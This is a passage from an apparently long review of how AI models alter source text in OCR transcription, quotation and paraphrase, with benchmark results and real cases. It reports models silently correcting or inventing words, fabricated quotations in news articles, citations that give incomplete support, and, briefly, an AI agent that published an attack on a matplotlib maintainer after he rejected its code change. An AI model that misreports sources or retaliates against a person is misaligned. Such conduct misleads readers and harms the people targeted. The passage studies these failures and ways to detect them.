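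The first part of this conclusion goes too far, because the attention figures are averages over all the words, most of which the model copied correctly. The second part is partly circular. The last layer's state largely determines the next token, so if the model is about to write "problem" in both cases, the two states will be similar for that reason alone. The similarity may therefore do little to explain why the model rewrites words.

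If words that change least are most at risk, models should be especially likely to correct one-letter typos. CHAOS-Bench, described in *MonkeyOCRv2* (2026), tests this by changing one character in two or three words on each of 500 page images from academic papers and measuring how many of those words a model copies as printed. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Improving OCR Faithfulness via Gated and Attenuated On-Policy Distillation* that Qwen3.5-2B preserved only 4% of them. In FaithC4, the larger Qwen3.5-4B copied 97% of scrambled words correctly. The models and page layouts differ, so the kind of typo can't explain the whole gap. But one-letter typos are much more common in real documents than scrambled words like "sdanartd", so FaithC4 may underestimate how often models correct ordinary mistakes.

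Like familiar words, familiar passages are a risk in transcription. Yao, Liao and colleagues found in *PAR* that VLMs tend to recite text they know instead of reading it from the image, and that they rely less on the image as the output gets longer.

### Absurd sentences, random letters and Ancient Greek

A model should depend more on its prior when it has less visual information. DeepSeek-OCR makes it possible to test this because it compresses a page image into a small number of visual tokens, as few as 64, from which a language model reconstructs the text. Liang, Ying and colleagues (*Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, 2026) ran it on 112 English pages and on altered versions of them. In one version, they replaced important words with absurd ones, so that "published in other issues of the Speaker" became "breadboxed in other whispers of the Squeaker". In others, they rearranged letters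 within words or filled the page with random strings. The table gives the average precision in three modes, from the most compressed to the least.

| Text on the page | Tiny | Small | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.0% | 95.2% | 97.9% |
| Absurd replacements | 76.8% | 91.6% | 97.3% |
| Two letters swapped in 10% of words | 78.1% | 88.1% | 93.8% |
| Letters shuffled in 10% of words | 76.7% | 86.6% | 94.0% |
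| Random letters throughout | 19.8% | 42.1% | 61.7% |

Absurd sentences barely affected the least compressed mode but lowered the most compressed mode's score by 11 points. The individual errors look like corrections. DeepSeek-OCR turned "Squeaker" into "Square" and "ayreadl" into "already". It also turned "eepetadr", a scrambled "repeated", into "expected", which is neither the printed word nor the intended one.

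Liang and colleagues treat the collapse on random letters as proof that most of the accuracy in the compressed modes comes from the prior. The collapse does show that the model needs ordinary language to read well, but it isn't evidence of correction, because a string like "EYuoV" has no correct form to restore. This also explains why random letters did the most damage here but usually the least in FaithC4's English test, where they were isolated words on otherwise normal pages.

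The random pages were legible, since PaddleOCR-v5, a traditional system, still scored 89.5% on them, down from 94.4% on normal text. Models that go directly from image to text did worse, to varying degrees. Qwen2.5-VL 72B fell from 98.7% to 56.8%, while MonkeyOCR 3B fell only from 97.4% to 80.0%. The evidence that traditional systems do better in this test comes only from PaddleOCR-v5. The other traditional system tested, MinerU, scored under 10% even on normal text because it treated the whole page as a single block.

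In *Reading or Guessing?*, Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026) tested whether the predictability of sentences or of words matters more. They rendered pages of Ancient Greek prose in two altered forms. One shuffled the order of the words in each sentence. The other shuffled the letters across each sentence but kept the word lengths, which turned most words into nonsense. They compared five VLMs with two traditional recognizers, Tesseract and Kraken.

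| Rise in median CER, Ancient Greek | Five VLMs | Tesseract and Kraken |
|---|---|---|
| Words shuffled | 0.2 to 0.6 points | up to 0.05 points |
| Letters shuffled | 12.6 to 42.5 points | 2.8 to 6.1 points |

The VLMs had little trouble transcribing text with nonsensical word order, but they struggled badly when the words themselves were nonsensical. The same happened on Arabic pages. Karamolegkou and colleagues point out that the models may have "repaired" the strange words towards real ones, or may just be bad at reading unfamiliar letter sequences.

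To find out how much a particular error depended on the image, they ran three of the models again without it and calculated the image gain of each token *t* in the transcription:

gain(*t*) = log P(*t* | image, prompt) − log P(*t* | prompt)

A gain near zero means that the model would have been about as likely to write the token without seeing the page. If the prior causes fluent wrong words, they should have a lower gain than small slips such as a wrong accent. In Greek, their gain was lower in olmOCR-2-7B, higher in Qwen3-VL-8B, and not significantly different in Qwen3-VL-2B. A wrong word that is real Greek therefore does not prove that the model ignored the image.

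### Archives, handwriting and street signs

All the alterations described so far are artificial. In *When Low CER is Not Enough*, Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026) tested 17 OCR systems on 175 real pages, mostly typewritten, from the archives of the Uruguayan military dictatorship of 1973 to 1985. The images came from microfilm, often in poor condition. When a system accepted a custom prompt, they told it to preserve spelling, not to invent missing text, and to mark unreadable text as "[ilegible]".

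VLMs did very well by the usual measure, character error rate (CER). Qwen 3.6 in reasoning mode had a median CER of 1.72%, compared with 5.74% for docTR, the best traditional system. But its mean CER was 11.17%, slightly worse than docTR's 10.23%, because VLMs occasionally left out much of a page or repeated the same words until they reached their output limit.

The more worrying errors hardly affected the CER:

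- Models corrected spelling, but inconsistently. Qwen corrected "avejas" and left "permamentes" alone.
- They wrote plausible words for patches of the page with no readable text, although the prompt told them to mark these. Different models invented different words for the same patch.
- They added names to lists of people, even when the list was clear.
- They replaced people and countries with other people and countries, usually where the image was legible.

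Replacing an eight-letter surname on a page of 2,000 characters takes at most eight edits, so it adds no more than 0.4 percentage points to the character error rate (CER), but the transcript may then name the wrong person as having been arrested. Gardella and colleagues give examples of these errors but did not count them, so their study shows that such errors can occur when the CER is low, but not how common they are.

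In *Gemini 3 Solves Handwriting Recognition and it’s a Bitter Lesson* (2025), the historian Mark Humphries tested Gemini 3 Pro on 50 handwritten English documents from the 18th and 19th centuries, ten times each. The character error rate was 1.67% and the word error rate 4.42%, which he compares to the rates of an early-career professional typist. He classed 61% of the errors as changes towards more probable text, mainly standardized spelling, capitals and punctuation. Names and numbers made up another 6%. He also estimates that the model kept non-modern spelling and capitals 99% of the time.

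Humphries reports no hallucinations, in contrast to the Uruguayan results. This is partly because he counts only insertions or replacements that do not derive from the text, so a corrected spelling or "these" for "those" is an error but not a hallucination. His documents were also in English, and he used a stronger model.

Signs and labels are harder to transcribe because they often contain codes, fragments and brand names that can't be predicted from a dictionary. In *When Semantics Mislead Vision*, Liu, Shu and colleagues (2025) changed "PULL" to "PULLa" in a photograph of a door sign, and models still answered "PULL". They then collected 1,730 test items from public sets of photographs, mostly involving such hard-to-predict text. People scored 96.8 out of 100 on F1, while GPT-4o scored 45.3 and Qwen2.5-VL scored 48.3. Both models are now old. The test also includes partly hidden text,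 low contrast and unusual fonts, so the models' expectations about likely words don't explain the whole gap.

OCR models can even substitute one writing system for another. *GlotOCR Bench* (2026) tested models on many scripts, including rare ones, and found that they often produced text in a different script, most often Latin, Arabic or Devanagari. Averaged over scripts, LightOn-OCR-2 did this 79% of the time. The output looks like competent text for the same reason "PULLa" does, but a reader can at least see that it is in the wrong script.

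### Attempts to stop the rewriting

The simplest remedy is to tell the model not to correct anything, which Lee and colleagues tried with two models. Without the instruction, Qwen3-VL-4B's WER was 2.04 points higher on scrambled pages than on clean ones. With it, the gap was 1.07 points, but WER on clean pages rose from 0.29% to 0.66%, so total WER on scrambled pages fell only from about 2.3% to 1.7%. Turning on reasoning made little further difference, and neither model produced any reasoning about the page. Larger models read clean pages better but were not consistently more faithful to altered ones. Models given the Uruguayan prompts, which also forbade correction, still corrected the text.

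Other methods change how a model chooses each token. Karamolegkou and colleagues tried two that compare the model's normal predictions with its predictions when given no image (M3ID) or a noisy one (VCD), and favour tokens that the real image supports. M3ID lowered the median CER of the two Qwen models by 1.1 and 1.7 points in Greek but raised it by 7.8 and 2.9 points in Arabic. VCD helped both models in Arabic and had no significant effect in Greek. Restricting the output to Greek characters raised the CER of both models by more than 60 points. None of these methods can be recommended without a test on the documents in question.

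Liu, Shu and colleagues looked for layers inside the model that were less inclined to hallucinate. They found that layers which paid more attention to the text in the image tended to favour the correct token. Their method picks the layer *k* with the most such attention and mixes its state *H*ₖ into that of the last layer, *H*_last:

*H* = 0.9 *H*_last + 0.1 *H*ₖ

This raised Qwen2.5-VL's score on their test from 48.3 to 53.8, still far below people's, without reducing its scores on the six other benchmarks. The result seems to conflict with FaithC4, where attention did not predict rewriting, but Liu, Shu and colleagues compared layers of a model, while Lee and colleagues compared words.

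Training has produced the largest improvement so far. Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3.5-2B on a mixture of normal pages and pages with altered text. The model made several attempts at each page and learned from the better ones. On altered pages, the reward combined overall similarity to the reference with the share of altered words copied exactly. A second model, which had the correct transcription, guided the first model less as it improved. After training, the model preserved 60% of altered words on CHAOS-Bench, up from 4%, and its score on a general test of document reading rose from 80 to 91. Reinforcement learning without the second model reached 51% on CHAOS-Bench, so most of the gain came from rewarding exact copies of altered words.

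### When correction helps and when it destroys evidence

Many users are better off when a model corrects "prbolem" to "problem". Someone who photographs a recipe or has an app read a notice aloud wants the intended word, and a search for "problem" will miss a page transcribed with "prbolem". The prior also helps with text that is hard to see. If a stain covers one letter of "patient", the context makes the word obvious, and such inference probably explains part of the VLMs' success with damaged microfilm.

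These two benefits are separate. The prior can help a model recover what the page says when the image is unclear, which is useful as long as the model marks where it is guessing. But if the image is clear, the prior can only make the transcription differ from the page. A developer could therefore discourage changes to legible text without giving up the help with unclear images, and Gemini-3-Flash's results on FaithC4 suggest that this is feasible.

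Silent correction is also a poor way to provide corrected text, because models are not very good at correcting even on request. Liang and Zhang (2025), in *Vision Language Models Are Not (Yet) Spelling Correctors*, collected images with real spelling mistakes in Chinese and English, and found that the VLMs they tested performed well below humans, especially at correcting the mistakes. It is safer to transcribe exactly and then correct in a separate, labelled step, because a user can always correct "prbolem" to "problem" but can't recover the original misspelling from the corrected word.

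In other tasks, the mistake is part of the information:

- **Exams.** A teacher needs to see a student's errors. *EDU-CIRCUIT-HW* (2026), a study of handwritten university coursework, has to instruct models to transcribe mistakes exactly as written. A model that fixed a wrong sign in an equation would give the student marks for someone else's work.
- **Medical records.** If a doctor writes "hydroxalazine", they may have meant hydroxyzine, an antihistamine, or hydralazine, which lowers blood pressure. An exact copy would make a pharmacist stop and ask. A corrected one could send the patient home with the wrong drug.
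- **Legal documents.** Suppose the signed trial plan reads "The trial my be extended". "May" is the likely correction, but lawyers arguing about whether an extension was optional would want to know that the crucial word contained a typo.
- **Historical records.** Spelling can be evidence of a writer's dialect or education, or of who typed a document. Human rights investigators use archives like the Uruguayan one to identify victims, so an invented name could mislead an investigation as well as spoil a transcription.

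### Why plausible errors are hard to notice

A reader or a spellchecker can catch a garbled word such as "prqblem", but the only way to catch a wrong word that is spelled correctly, such as "problem", is to compare it with the page. FromThePage, a transcription platform for libraries and archives, calls this danger "seductive plausibility" in a 2025 post. Wrong numbers are even harder to notice, because nearly any number looks plausible. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) gives examples of errors on clean pages, including a museum's conversion rate that changed from 26% to 20% and a skill score of 92 that became 90, the score printed next to it.

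VLMs' errors are more often plausible. When Karamolegkou and colleagues examined misread words in scanned Greek editions, the VLMs' output was a real Greek word 27% of the time, compared with 17% for Kraken and 21% for Tesseract. In Arabic, the figures were 45% for the VLMs, 22% for Kraken and 34% for Tesseract.

Even a careful comparison can fail, because proofreaders, like models, tend to see the words they expect. People read words with scrambled letters fairly easily, so someone checking "problem" against "prbolem" may see the same word twice. Proofreaders may also be looking for the wrong kind of mistake. Humphries cites research in which 68% of typists' errors were mechanical, such as hitting a neighbouring key, and those tend to produce obvious nonsense. *When Models Disagree...Transcription Accuracy Improves Significantly*, a follow-up to his earlier test, reports that Gemini 3 still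 makes around four or five errors per page, not counting capitals and punctuation. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the errors fall on names and numbers.

The follow-up's title suggests another check, comparing transcriptions by several models. This should work well for invented text, since the models in the Uruguayan study filled the same unreadable patch with different words. It should work less well for corrected spelling, because models with similar priors are likely to make the same correction. A traditional OCR program may be a better comparison for catching those corrections. It will make more mistakes overall, but it has no particular tendency to turn "prbolem" into "problem". Gardella and colleagues also suggest combining the two kinds of system, though they caution that more experiments are needed to confirm that their errors occur in different places.

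## Quotation: exact words and adequate support

A wrong word in a transcription can go unnoticed for years because nobody compares it with the page. A false quotation in the news is easier to discover because the person quoted may read it. In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh read an article in the technology publication *Ars Technica* and found quotations attributed to him that he had never written.

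Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the Python charting library matplotlib, rejected a code change from an account that appeared to be an AI agent. The account then published a blog post attacking him. He described the episode on his own blog, and *Ars Technica* published quotations attributed to it. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh complained that the quotations "were not written by me, never existed". His site blocks AI programs from reading it, so he guessed that a chatbot had failed to open the page and made up something plausible.

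Benj Edwards, the reporter responsible, gave a different account, which Aftermath's *Story About AI (Being Mean) Gets Pulled Because Journalist Used AI* reprints. He was working from bed with COVID and a fever. He first tried an experimental AI tool meant to extract verbatim passages from Shambaugh's post, but it would not process the post, which described harassment. He then pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why, and "inadvertently ended up with a paraphrased version of Shambaugh's words". The paraphrase went into his notes as quotations, and he did not check them against the blog.

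Shambaugh guessed that the model had no source and invented the words. Edwards says it had the whole post, in which case it may have made no mistake. He does not say whether ChatGPT put the sentences in quotation marks. If it offered them as a summary, they were acceptable until they became quotations in his notes, and so were presented as the post's exact words.

Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026) calls the quotations "fabricated", while Edwards calls them paraphrased. Both descriptions can be right, because a fair paraphrase of a blog post is still a fabricated quotation if it is presented as the blogger's exact words. The publication retracted the article and later fired Edwards, according to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* (2026).

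It is harder to say whether the quotations kept the gist. One had Shambaugh warning that inaccurate material about a person "can become part of a persistent public record". That is close to what he wrote in his next post, where he worried that one person with a hundred agents could publish defamatory rants about thousands of people. He also called the false quotations "nice" before pointing out that they weren't his.

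404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reproduces another fabricated quotation, in which Shambaugh supposedly said that the line between human intent and machine output would "grow harder to trace", and that volunteer communities would need tools and norms to cope. In a passage from his original post that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes, Shambaugh wrote that an AI had tried to "bully its way into your software" by attacking his reputation, and he called this "a real and present threat". If ChatGPT was paraphrasing that passage, it lost most of the meaning, because it turned an attack that had already happened into a trend for communities to prepare for. If it was paraphrasing another part of the post, the loss may be smaller.

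### When there was nothing to paraphrase

A month later, a similar case involved a much more senior journalist, Peter Vandermeersch, who had edited the Dutch newspaper *NRC* and run the Irish business of the publisher Mediahuis. Desmarais (2026), in *Senior European journalist suspended for publishing AI-generated quotes*, reports that *NRC* found dozens of false quotations in 15 of his 53 articles. Seven of the people quoted confirmed that they had never made the statements.

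In *I am admitting my mistake*, Vandermeersch explained that he had used ChatGPT, Perplexity and a Google tool to summarize reports, and then worked from the summaries. He said he should have presented the words as paraphrases, and that some of them reflected his own interpretation. He also admitted he had not corrected the quotations when he first learned that some were wrong.

This explanation assumes that a real statement lay behind each quotation. One of the people he quoted disputed that in the *Columbia Journalism Review*'s *Did I Really Say That?* (2026). She replied that her words could not be a paraphrase "because they did not exist". She had spent some time looking for anything she might have said about "immersive knowledge". Google's AI search summary sent her to someone else's speech, which quoted her on a different subject.

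Removing the quotation marks shows how the cases differ. "Shambaugh warned that false material about a person can stay on the public record" is a reasonable report of his views. But a sentence saying that the CJR writer had spoken about immersive knowledge would still be wrong, as far as she could establish. Vandermeersch's remedy would therefore repair some false quotations but not others. The confirmations *NRC* obtained don't show how many quotations were of each kind, because a person can truthfully deny having said something that matches their opinion.

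AI can also damage a quotation that was once correct. Rosenbaum (2026), in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, reports that 26 quotations in his book about AI and truth failed a later check. He had used AI to refine his language, among other things, and he says it "fixed" some quotations during editing. If so, the mistake resembles the transcription error that turns "prbolem" into "problem", except that the original wording was correct.

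Five rounds of editing and more than 4,000 tracked changes did not remove the errors. Rosenbaum says he and his editors caught the obvious ones, such as dead links, but missed some that read smoothly. His explanation may not cover every case. One of the 26 was a remark that the journalist Kara Swisher never made, which could be an altered quotation or an invented one. Earlier drafts could settle this, since an altered quotation should be correct in at least one of them.

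### How often models quote exactly

These cases show how false quotations get into print, but not how often models produce them. A BBC audit from February 2025 gives one estimate for news. BBC journalists reviewed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to 100 questions about current events and found that 13% of the quotations attributed to BBC articles differed from the original or did not appear in the article. Those systems are now old, and the 13% includes both quotations with one changed word and invented ones.

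Later that year, the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, published a larger audit of about 3,000 answers in 14 languages. They found serious sourcing problems in 31% of the answers. That category includes missing and misleading attributions, so the figure does not measure misquotation either.

*VETSCORE* (Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues, 2026) provides the breakdown that the news audits lack. It tested six models on 67 questions based on real queries to a veterinary information service, each with up to ten research articles. The models had to support each claim with excerpts from the articles and give the source and line numbers. A program searched the articles for each of the roughly 12,600 excerpts. If it found no match, another model sorted the excerpt into one of three classes: different only in formatting, a faithful paraphrase, or at least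 partly fabricated.

The table below shows the percentage of each model's excerpts in each category. Kartáč and colleagues report running totals, so most of these figures are differences between two of theirs.

| Model | Exact, on the cited lines | Exact, but elsewhere in the source | Exact apart from ellipses | Formatting differs | Faithful paraphrase | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
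| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93.3 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.5 | 1.1 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.1 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 84.4 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.2 | 0.5 | 14.5 | 1.3 | 2.8 | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 71.4 | 5.6 | 12.4 | 1.6 | 7.1 | 1.9 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 41.5 | 8.2 | 9.8 | 2.7 | 23.3 | 14.5 |

Claude Opus 4.6 matched its source exactly in 88.5% of excerpts. The total rises to 99.7% if ellipses, formatting differences, wrong line numbers and faithful paraphrases are accepted. The same allowances raise the total for Mistral Small 4, a much smaller model, from 41.5% to 85.5%. Five of the six models convey what an article says almost equally well, with totals between 98.1% and 99.8%, although their rates of exact quotation range from 71% to 93%.

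The models' quotations were also inexact for different reasons. GPT-5.4 usually missed an exact match because it had shortened the passage with an ellipsis, which at least shows the reader that words are missing. Mistral Small 4 more often reworded the passage without indicating the change.

Gemini 3.1 Pro decided which unmatched excerpts were paraphrases and which were fabrications, so the split depends on its accuracy. Kartáč and colleagues labelled 100 unmatched excerpts by hand, and Gemini agreed with them on 89. It caught 16 of the 19 fabricated excerpts. Of the 50 it called faithful paraphrases, 8 were not, and at least two of those were fabrications. These errors matter little for Opus 4.6, because only about 7% of its excerpts needed sorting. But about 40% of Mistral's did, so its true fabrication rate could easily be a few percentage points higher or lower.

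Even when an excerpt matched the source, the claim beside it was not always sound. Veterinary students and practitioners examined 4,068 claims, all from passages whose excerpts the program had found in the source, and judged almost half of the claims unverified. They sometimes disagreed with one another, but the proportion is far too large to be explained by a few borderline cases.

### Court filings and scholarly citations

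Lawyers have had to distinguish false quotations from inadequate support because AI-written court filings contain both. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with such filings. He labels an error "Fabricated" when the case or other authority cited does not exist, "False Quotes" when the quoted words do not appear in the authority cited, and "Misrepresented" when a real authority does not say what the filing claims. A single filing can have several labels.

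Either of the last two errors can occur alone. A lawyer might state a court's rule correctly but put quotation marks around words the judge didn't use. Or a lawyer might copy a sentence exactly from Justice White's opinion in *Masson* but present it as the Court's ruling, even though White was criticizing that ruling. A search would find the words in *Masson*, but a judge who relied on them would apply the wrong test.

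The database's labels are more useful than its totals, because it includes only filings that a court noticed and discussed, and nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings passed without comment. Opposing lawyers and judges can find an invented case with one search, but they have to read a real case to discover that a filing misrepresents it, so misrepresentation is probably more common than the database suggests.

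In research on scholarly publishing, a "quotation error" is usually a citation that misreports the content of the cited work, whether or not it contains a quotation. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the term this way in *Detection and Interpretability Analysis of Quotation Errors by Large Language Models*. They cite a study of 3,347 citations in psychology journals, which found that only 81.2% were accurate, and another of 250 citations in leading science journals, which found errors in 25%.

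Those figures are sometimes a useful reminder that human authors misreport sources too. But they measure errors of meaning, while the BBC checked whether the quoted words appeared in its articles, so they are not a human baseline for the BBC's 13%.

Older research on quotation errors separates major errors from minor ones, and one later version defines a minor error as having minimal impact on the source's meaning. Huang and colleagues drop such distinctions because they want to detect errors, not measure their severity. In one of their datasets, they combine partly supported and unsupported citations under the label "contradict". That may be convenient for training a detector, but it would be misleading in a report on a model's citations, because most incomplete support involves no contradiction.

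### Exact quotations that support only part of a claim

*Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the difference between exactness and support can be. The researchers generated 222 clinical questions from four American guidelines on heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. For each question, they gave 14 models the same relevant guideline sections. The models had to follow every clinical claim with a short word-for-word quotation and the name of the section it came from.

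The evaluation then put each answer through a sequence of checks:

1. A language model picks out the sentences that make a checkable clinical claim.
2. A program checks whether a citation covers the claim. A citation counts only for the claim sentence nearest before it.
3. The program searches the cited section for the quoted words. It allows differences in capitals, minor symbols and formatting, and an ellipsis in the middle.
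4. An LLM judge decides whether the surviving quotations support the claim fully, partly or not at all, or contradict it. The judge sees the question, the claim and the quotations, but not the rest of the guideline.

Like a busy clinician, the judge in the fourth step reads the answer and the quotation without opening the guideline. The judge should mark a claim as partly supported if the quotation leaves something out, even if the claim is true and the guideline contains it.

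The table shows the results for 7 of the 14 models as percentages of all the claims each model made. The last column is an estimate of how many claims would have full support if the model had chosen better quotations.

| Model | Has a citation | Has a verbatim quotation | Fully supported | With better quotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 100.0 | 99.1 | 78.3 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 92.7 |
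| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 100.0 | 73.5 | 92.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 37.1 | 85.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 98.5 | 97.9 | 33.1 | 88.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 56.5 | 24.9 | 38.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 49.6 | 36.3 | 13.2 | 29.3 |

Claude Opus 5 is the clearest example of exact quotation without adequate support. It made 658 claims and attached verbatim quotations to 645 of them (98.0%). All of its 1,065 quotations passed the string check, and 99.5% matched character for character. But the judge found full support for only 244 claims, or 37.1% of the 658. It found partial support for another 399 and no support for two. GPT-5.4 quoted slightly less exactly, but its quotations fully supported about twice the share of claims.

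In a typical failure, Opus 5 wrote that a pregnant patient should be told about taking 81 mg of aspirin a day from 12 weeks' gestation to reduce her risk of preeclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure. The quotation beneath gave the dose and purpose but not the starting week. A doctor who read both could not tell whether "12 weeks" came from the guideline or from the model.

Zhang and colleagues sorted the 401 claims with incomplete support by what was wrong. In 347, the claim contained a detail that the quotation did not mention, such as the 12 weeks. In 40, it made a recommendation sound stronger, for example by turning "should" into "must". In 9, it applied to too many people, and in the other 5, it turned an association into a cause.

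A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then looked for the missing details in the guideline sections that each model had read. It found enough to complete the support for 316 more of Opus 5's claims, which raised the total from 244 to 560 of 658, or 85.1%. Most of the gap between 98.0% and 37.1% therefore came from quoting too little rather than from making things up.

In these 316 failures, the quotation is verbatim and the claim is faithful to the guideline, but the quotation is too short or too poorly chosen to show the reader that the claim is faithful. The failures fit neither kind of error in the table of trial outputs at the start, so an evaluator who recorded only wording errors and meaning errors would miss them.

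Better quotations cannot fix the other 98 claims. Thirteen had no verbatim quotation. For 31, the search found no adequate evidence for the extra detail. The remaining 54 overstated the strength, scope or causal meaning of the guideline. If the guideline uses "should" and the claim uses "must", quoting another paragraph will not correct the mismatch.

The 85.1% is an estimate of what Opus 5 could have supported from its reading, and users would not see the extra quotations unless a developer added the search to the product. The estimate also depends on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which both filtered the claims and judged their support. Its verdicts on support seem reliable. Two of the researchers labelled 70 cases without seeing its answers, and its agreement with each of them (0.86 and 0.81 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement) was about as high as their agreement with each other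 (0.85). Its agreement with one of two alternative judges was lower, at 0.65.

Long sentences explain part of the result, since a sentence with four details needs more evidence than one with a single detail. Opus 5 wrote many more sentences longer than 35 words than GPT-5.4 did. But it still did worse when Zhang and colleagues compared only sentences of similar length.

The smallest models failed for more basic reasons. Only 69% of Claude Haiku 4.5's quotations passed the string check, and it often added a recap without citations. Some of this was a failure to follow the required format. Haiku also put quoted evidence directly into its sentences, and many of those sentences had too little left to count as claims once the program stripped out the citations. The evaluation kept only 345 of Haiku's 792 sentences.

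All of these scores come from favourable conditions. The questions had answers in the guidelines, and the models did not have to find the right documents on the open web. A fully supported answer can still be incorrect medical advice if the guideline is out of date.

Support is even harder to assess when an answer contains links but no quotations. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models that searched the web and wrote reports with links. GPT-5.4's links always worked, and 94% led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported the cited claim only 48% of the time. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, reached 77%.

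When Onweller and colleagues let models search more, by raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of claims supported by their cited sources fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Their method may exaggerate the problem, because it treats a link as the source for all the uncited sentences before it in a passage, including some that the model may not have meant to attribute to that source. But the decline is large, and they used the same method at every search depth.

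### Three ways to guarantee exact words

Developers can check a quotation after the model writes it, have a program insert it, or prevent the model from writing anything that is not in the source, so they do not have to rely on the model to copy accurately.

**A string check after generation** is the simplest of these. A program applies the occurrence test to the text between the quotation marks. If the words are not in the source, the program can remove the quotation marks, delete the sentence or ask the model to try again. Removing the marks is safe only if the sentence is a faithful paraphrase, as the CJR writer's case shows. This check would have caught the quotations falsely attributed to Shambaugh's blog post, which was only a couple of pages long.

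The result depends on what the program accepts as a match. Suppose it allows ellipses, and a model quotes the trial plan as: "The trial may be extended to 14 March if ... patients enrol." Every remaining word is in the plan and in the right order, so the quotation passes. But the ellipsis replaces "fewer than 200", so a reader might think that any enrolment permits an extension.

The program also has to search for each excerpt in the cited lines. In the veterinary test, 8% of Mistral Small 4's excerpts were exact but came from lines other than those cited. This error is a small nuisance in a research article, but in a court judgment or an interview it can mean attributing one person's words to another.

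**Pointers to source sentences** let a model quote without copying the text itself. The developer numbers the sentences of the source, the model writes only a number, and a program inserts the matching sentence. Kartáč and colleagues describe an earlier system, LongCite, that works this way. Anthropic offers developers a similar feature, which Onweller and colleagues say returns the character position of the cited text.

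With pointers, the model cannot turn "may" into "will" inside a quotation, because it never writes the quoted words. It can still point to the wrong sentence. The inserted sentence is also only as accurate as the stored text. If an OCR system has silently corrected a typo, every quotation of that passage will contain the correction. A sentence may also depend on its neighbour. If the trial plan's next sentence were "The ethics committee must approve any extension", a pointer to the first sentence alone would leave out a second condition.

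**Restricted decoding** controls the model while it writes. As soon as the model opens a quotation, the program allows only tokens that continue some passage in the source. Let *q* be the quotation so far, and let *A*(*q*) be the set of tokens that follow *q* somewhere in the source. The program replaces the model's probability *P*(*t*) for each next token *t* with:

*P*′(*t*) = *P*(*t*) / (sum of *P*(*s*) over all *s* in *A*(*q*)) if *t* is in *A*(*q*), and 0 otherwise

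Suppose the model has written "The trial", and its next word would be "will" with probability 0.6, "may" with probability 0.3 and something else with probability 0.1. If "The trial" occurs only once in the plan, in the sentence about the extension, the restriction allows only "may", so the probability of "may" becomes 1 and the model cannot write "will" by mistake.

Now suppose the plan also contains the sentence "The trial will close early if serious side effects occur." Both words are now possible, and "will" has a probability of 0.6/0.9, or 67%. If the model outputs "will", the program makes it copy the rest of that sentence. The user, who asked about an extension, then gets an exact quotation about closing early. A source with no relevant sentence causes a similar problem, because the model has to quote something unless the developer also lets it end the quotation and report that it found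 nothing.

All three methods can let through an exact quotation that gives inadequate support. Output (d), "The trial may be extended to 14 March", passes a string check. Restricted decoding also permits it if the model can stop before the end of a sentence. A pointer would bring in the whole sentence, including the condition about enrolment, but not the condition in the next sentence. None of the methods compares the quotation with the claim it is supposed to support, so a model could still cite the complete, exact sentence as support for the claim that the extension is certain.

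Checking support therefore needs a separate judgement of meaning, from a person or a model. This is less dependable than a string search, because LLM judges often fail to notice that a condition has been removed. Clearer instructions to the answering model also help somewhat. When Zhang and colleagues told models that the quotations must support every point of a claim, support improved for most of them, though a gap remained, and the rate of exact quotation hardly changed.

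Exact quotations may make weak support harder to notice. Kartáč and colleagues cite research in which citations made people less critical of an answer, whether or not the citations were correct. A word-for-word quotation looks like stronger evidence than a link, and a reader who confirms that the words are in the source may not check whether they support the claim. Developers could easily display the sentences before and after each quotation. When a quotation leaves out a condition, one of those sentences often contains it.

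## Paraphrase: small wording changes that alter the meaning

A writer who isn't sure of a source's exact words can paraphrase instead of quoting. The paraphrase still has to keep the meaning, which can depend on one or two short words.

Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, suggests testing whether a change matters by looking for a situation that the source permits and the rewrite rules out. For example, a mineral containing 1.49 percent water fits a source that says "roughly 1.5 percent water" but not a rewrite that says "exactly 1.5 percent". The test doesn't require measuring the mineral's actual water content.

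| Type of word | Source | Rewrite | Fits the source but not the rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge | Happiness at a birth "may be strongest" the first time | It "is strongest" the first time | A second child brings just as much |
| Negation | The drug does not raise blood pressure | The drug raises blood pressure | Blood pressure stays the same |
| Quantifier | Some streams | All streams | One stream is an exception |
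| Condition or scope | Among retail clients in Asia-Pacific, use of digital advice tools rose 12% | Use of digital advice tools rose 12% | Use fell everywhere else |
| Tense | Coffee "did not result in" more early heartbeats | Coffee "does not significantly increase" them | It does in people unlike the participants |
| Unit | 500 micrograms | 500 milligrams | The dose is 0.5 mg |

Language models wrote the rewrites about happiness and coffee. The Asia-Pacific example is adapted from *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), which uses similar sentences to test whether a summarizer drops the qualifiers.

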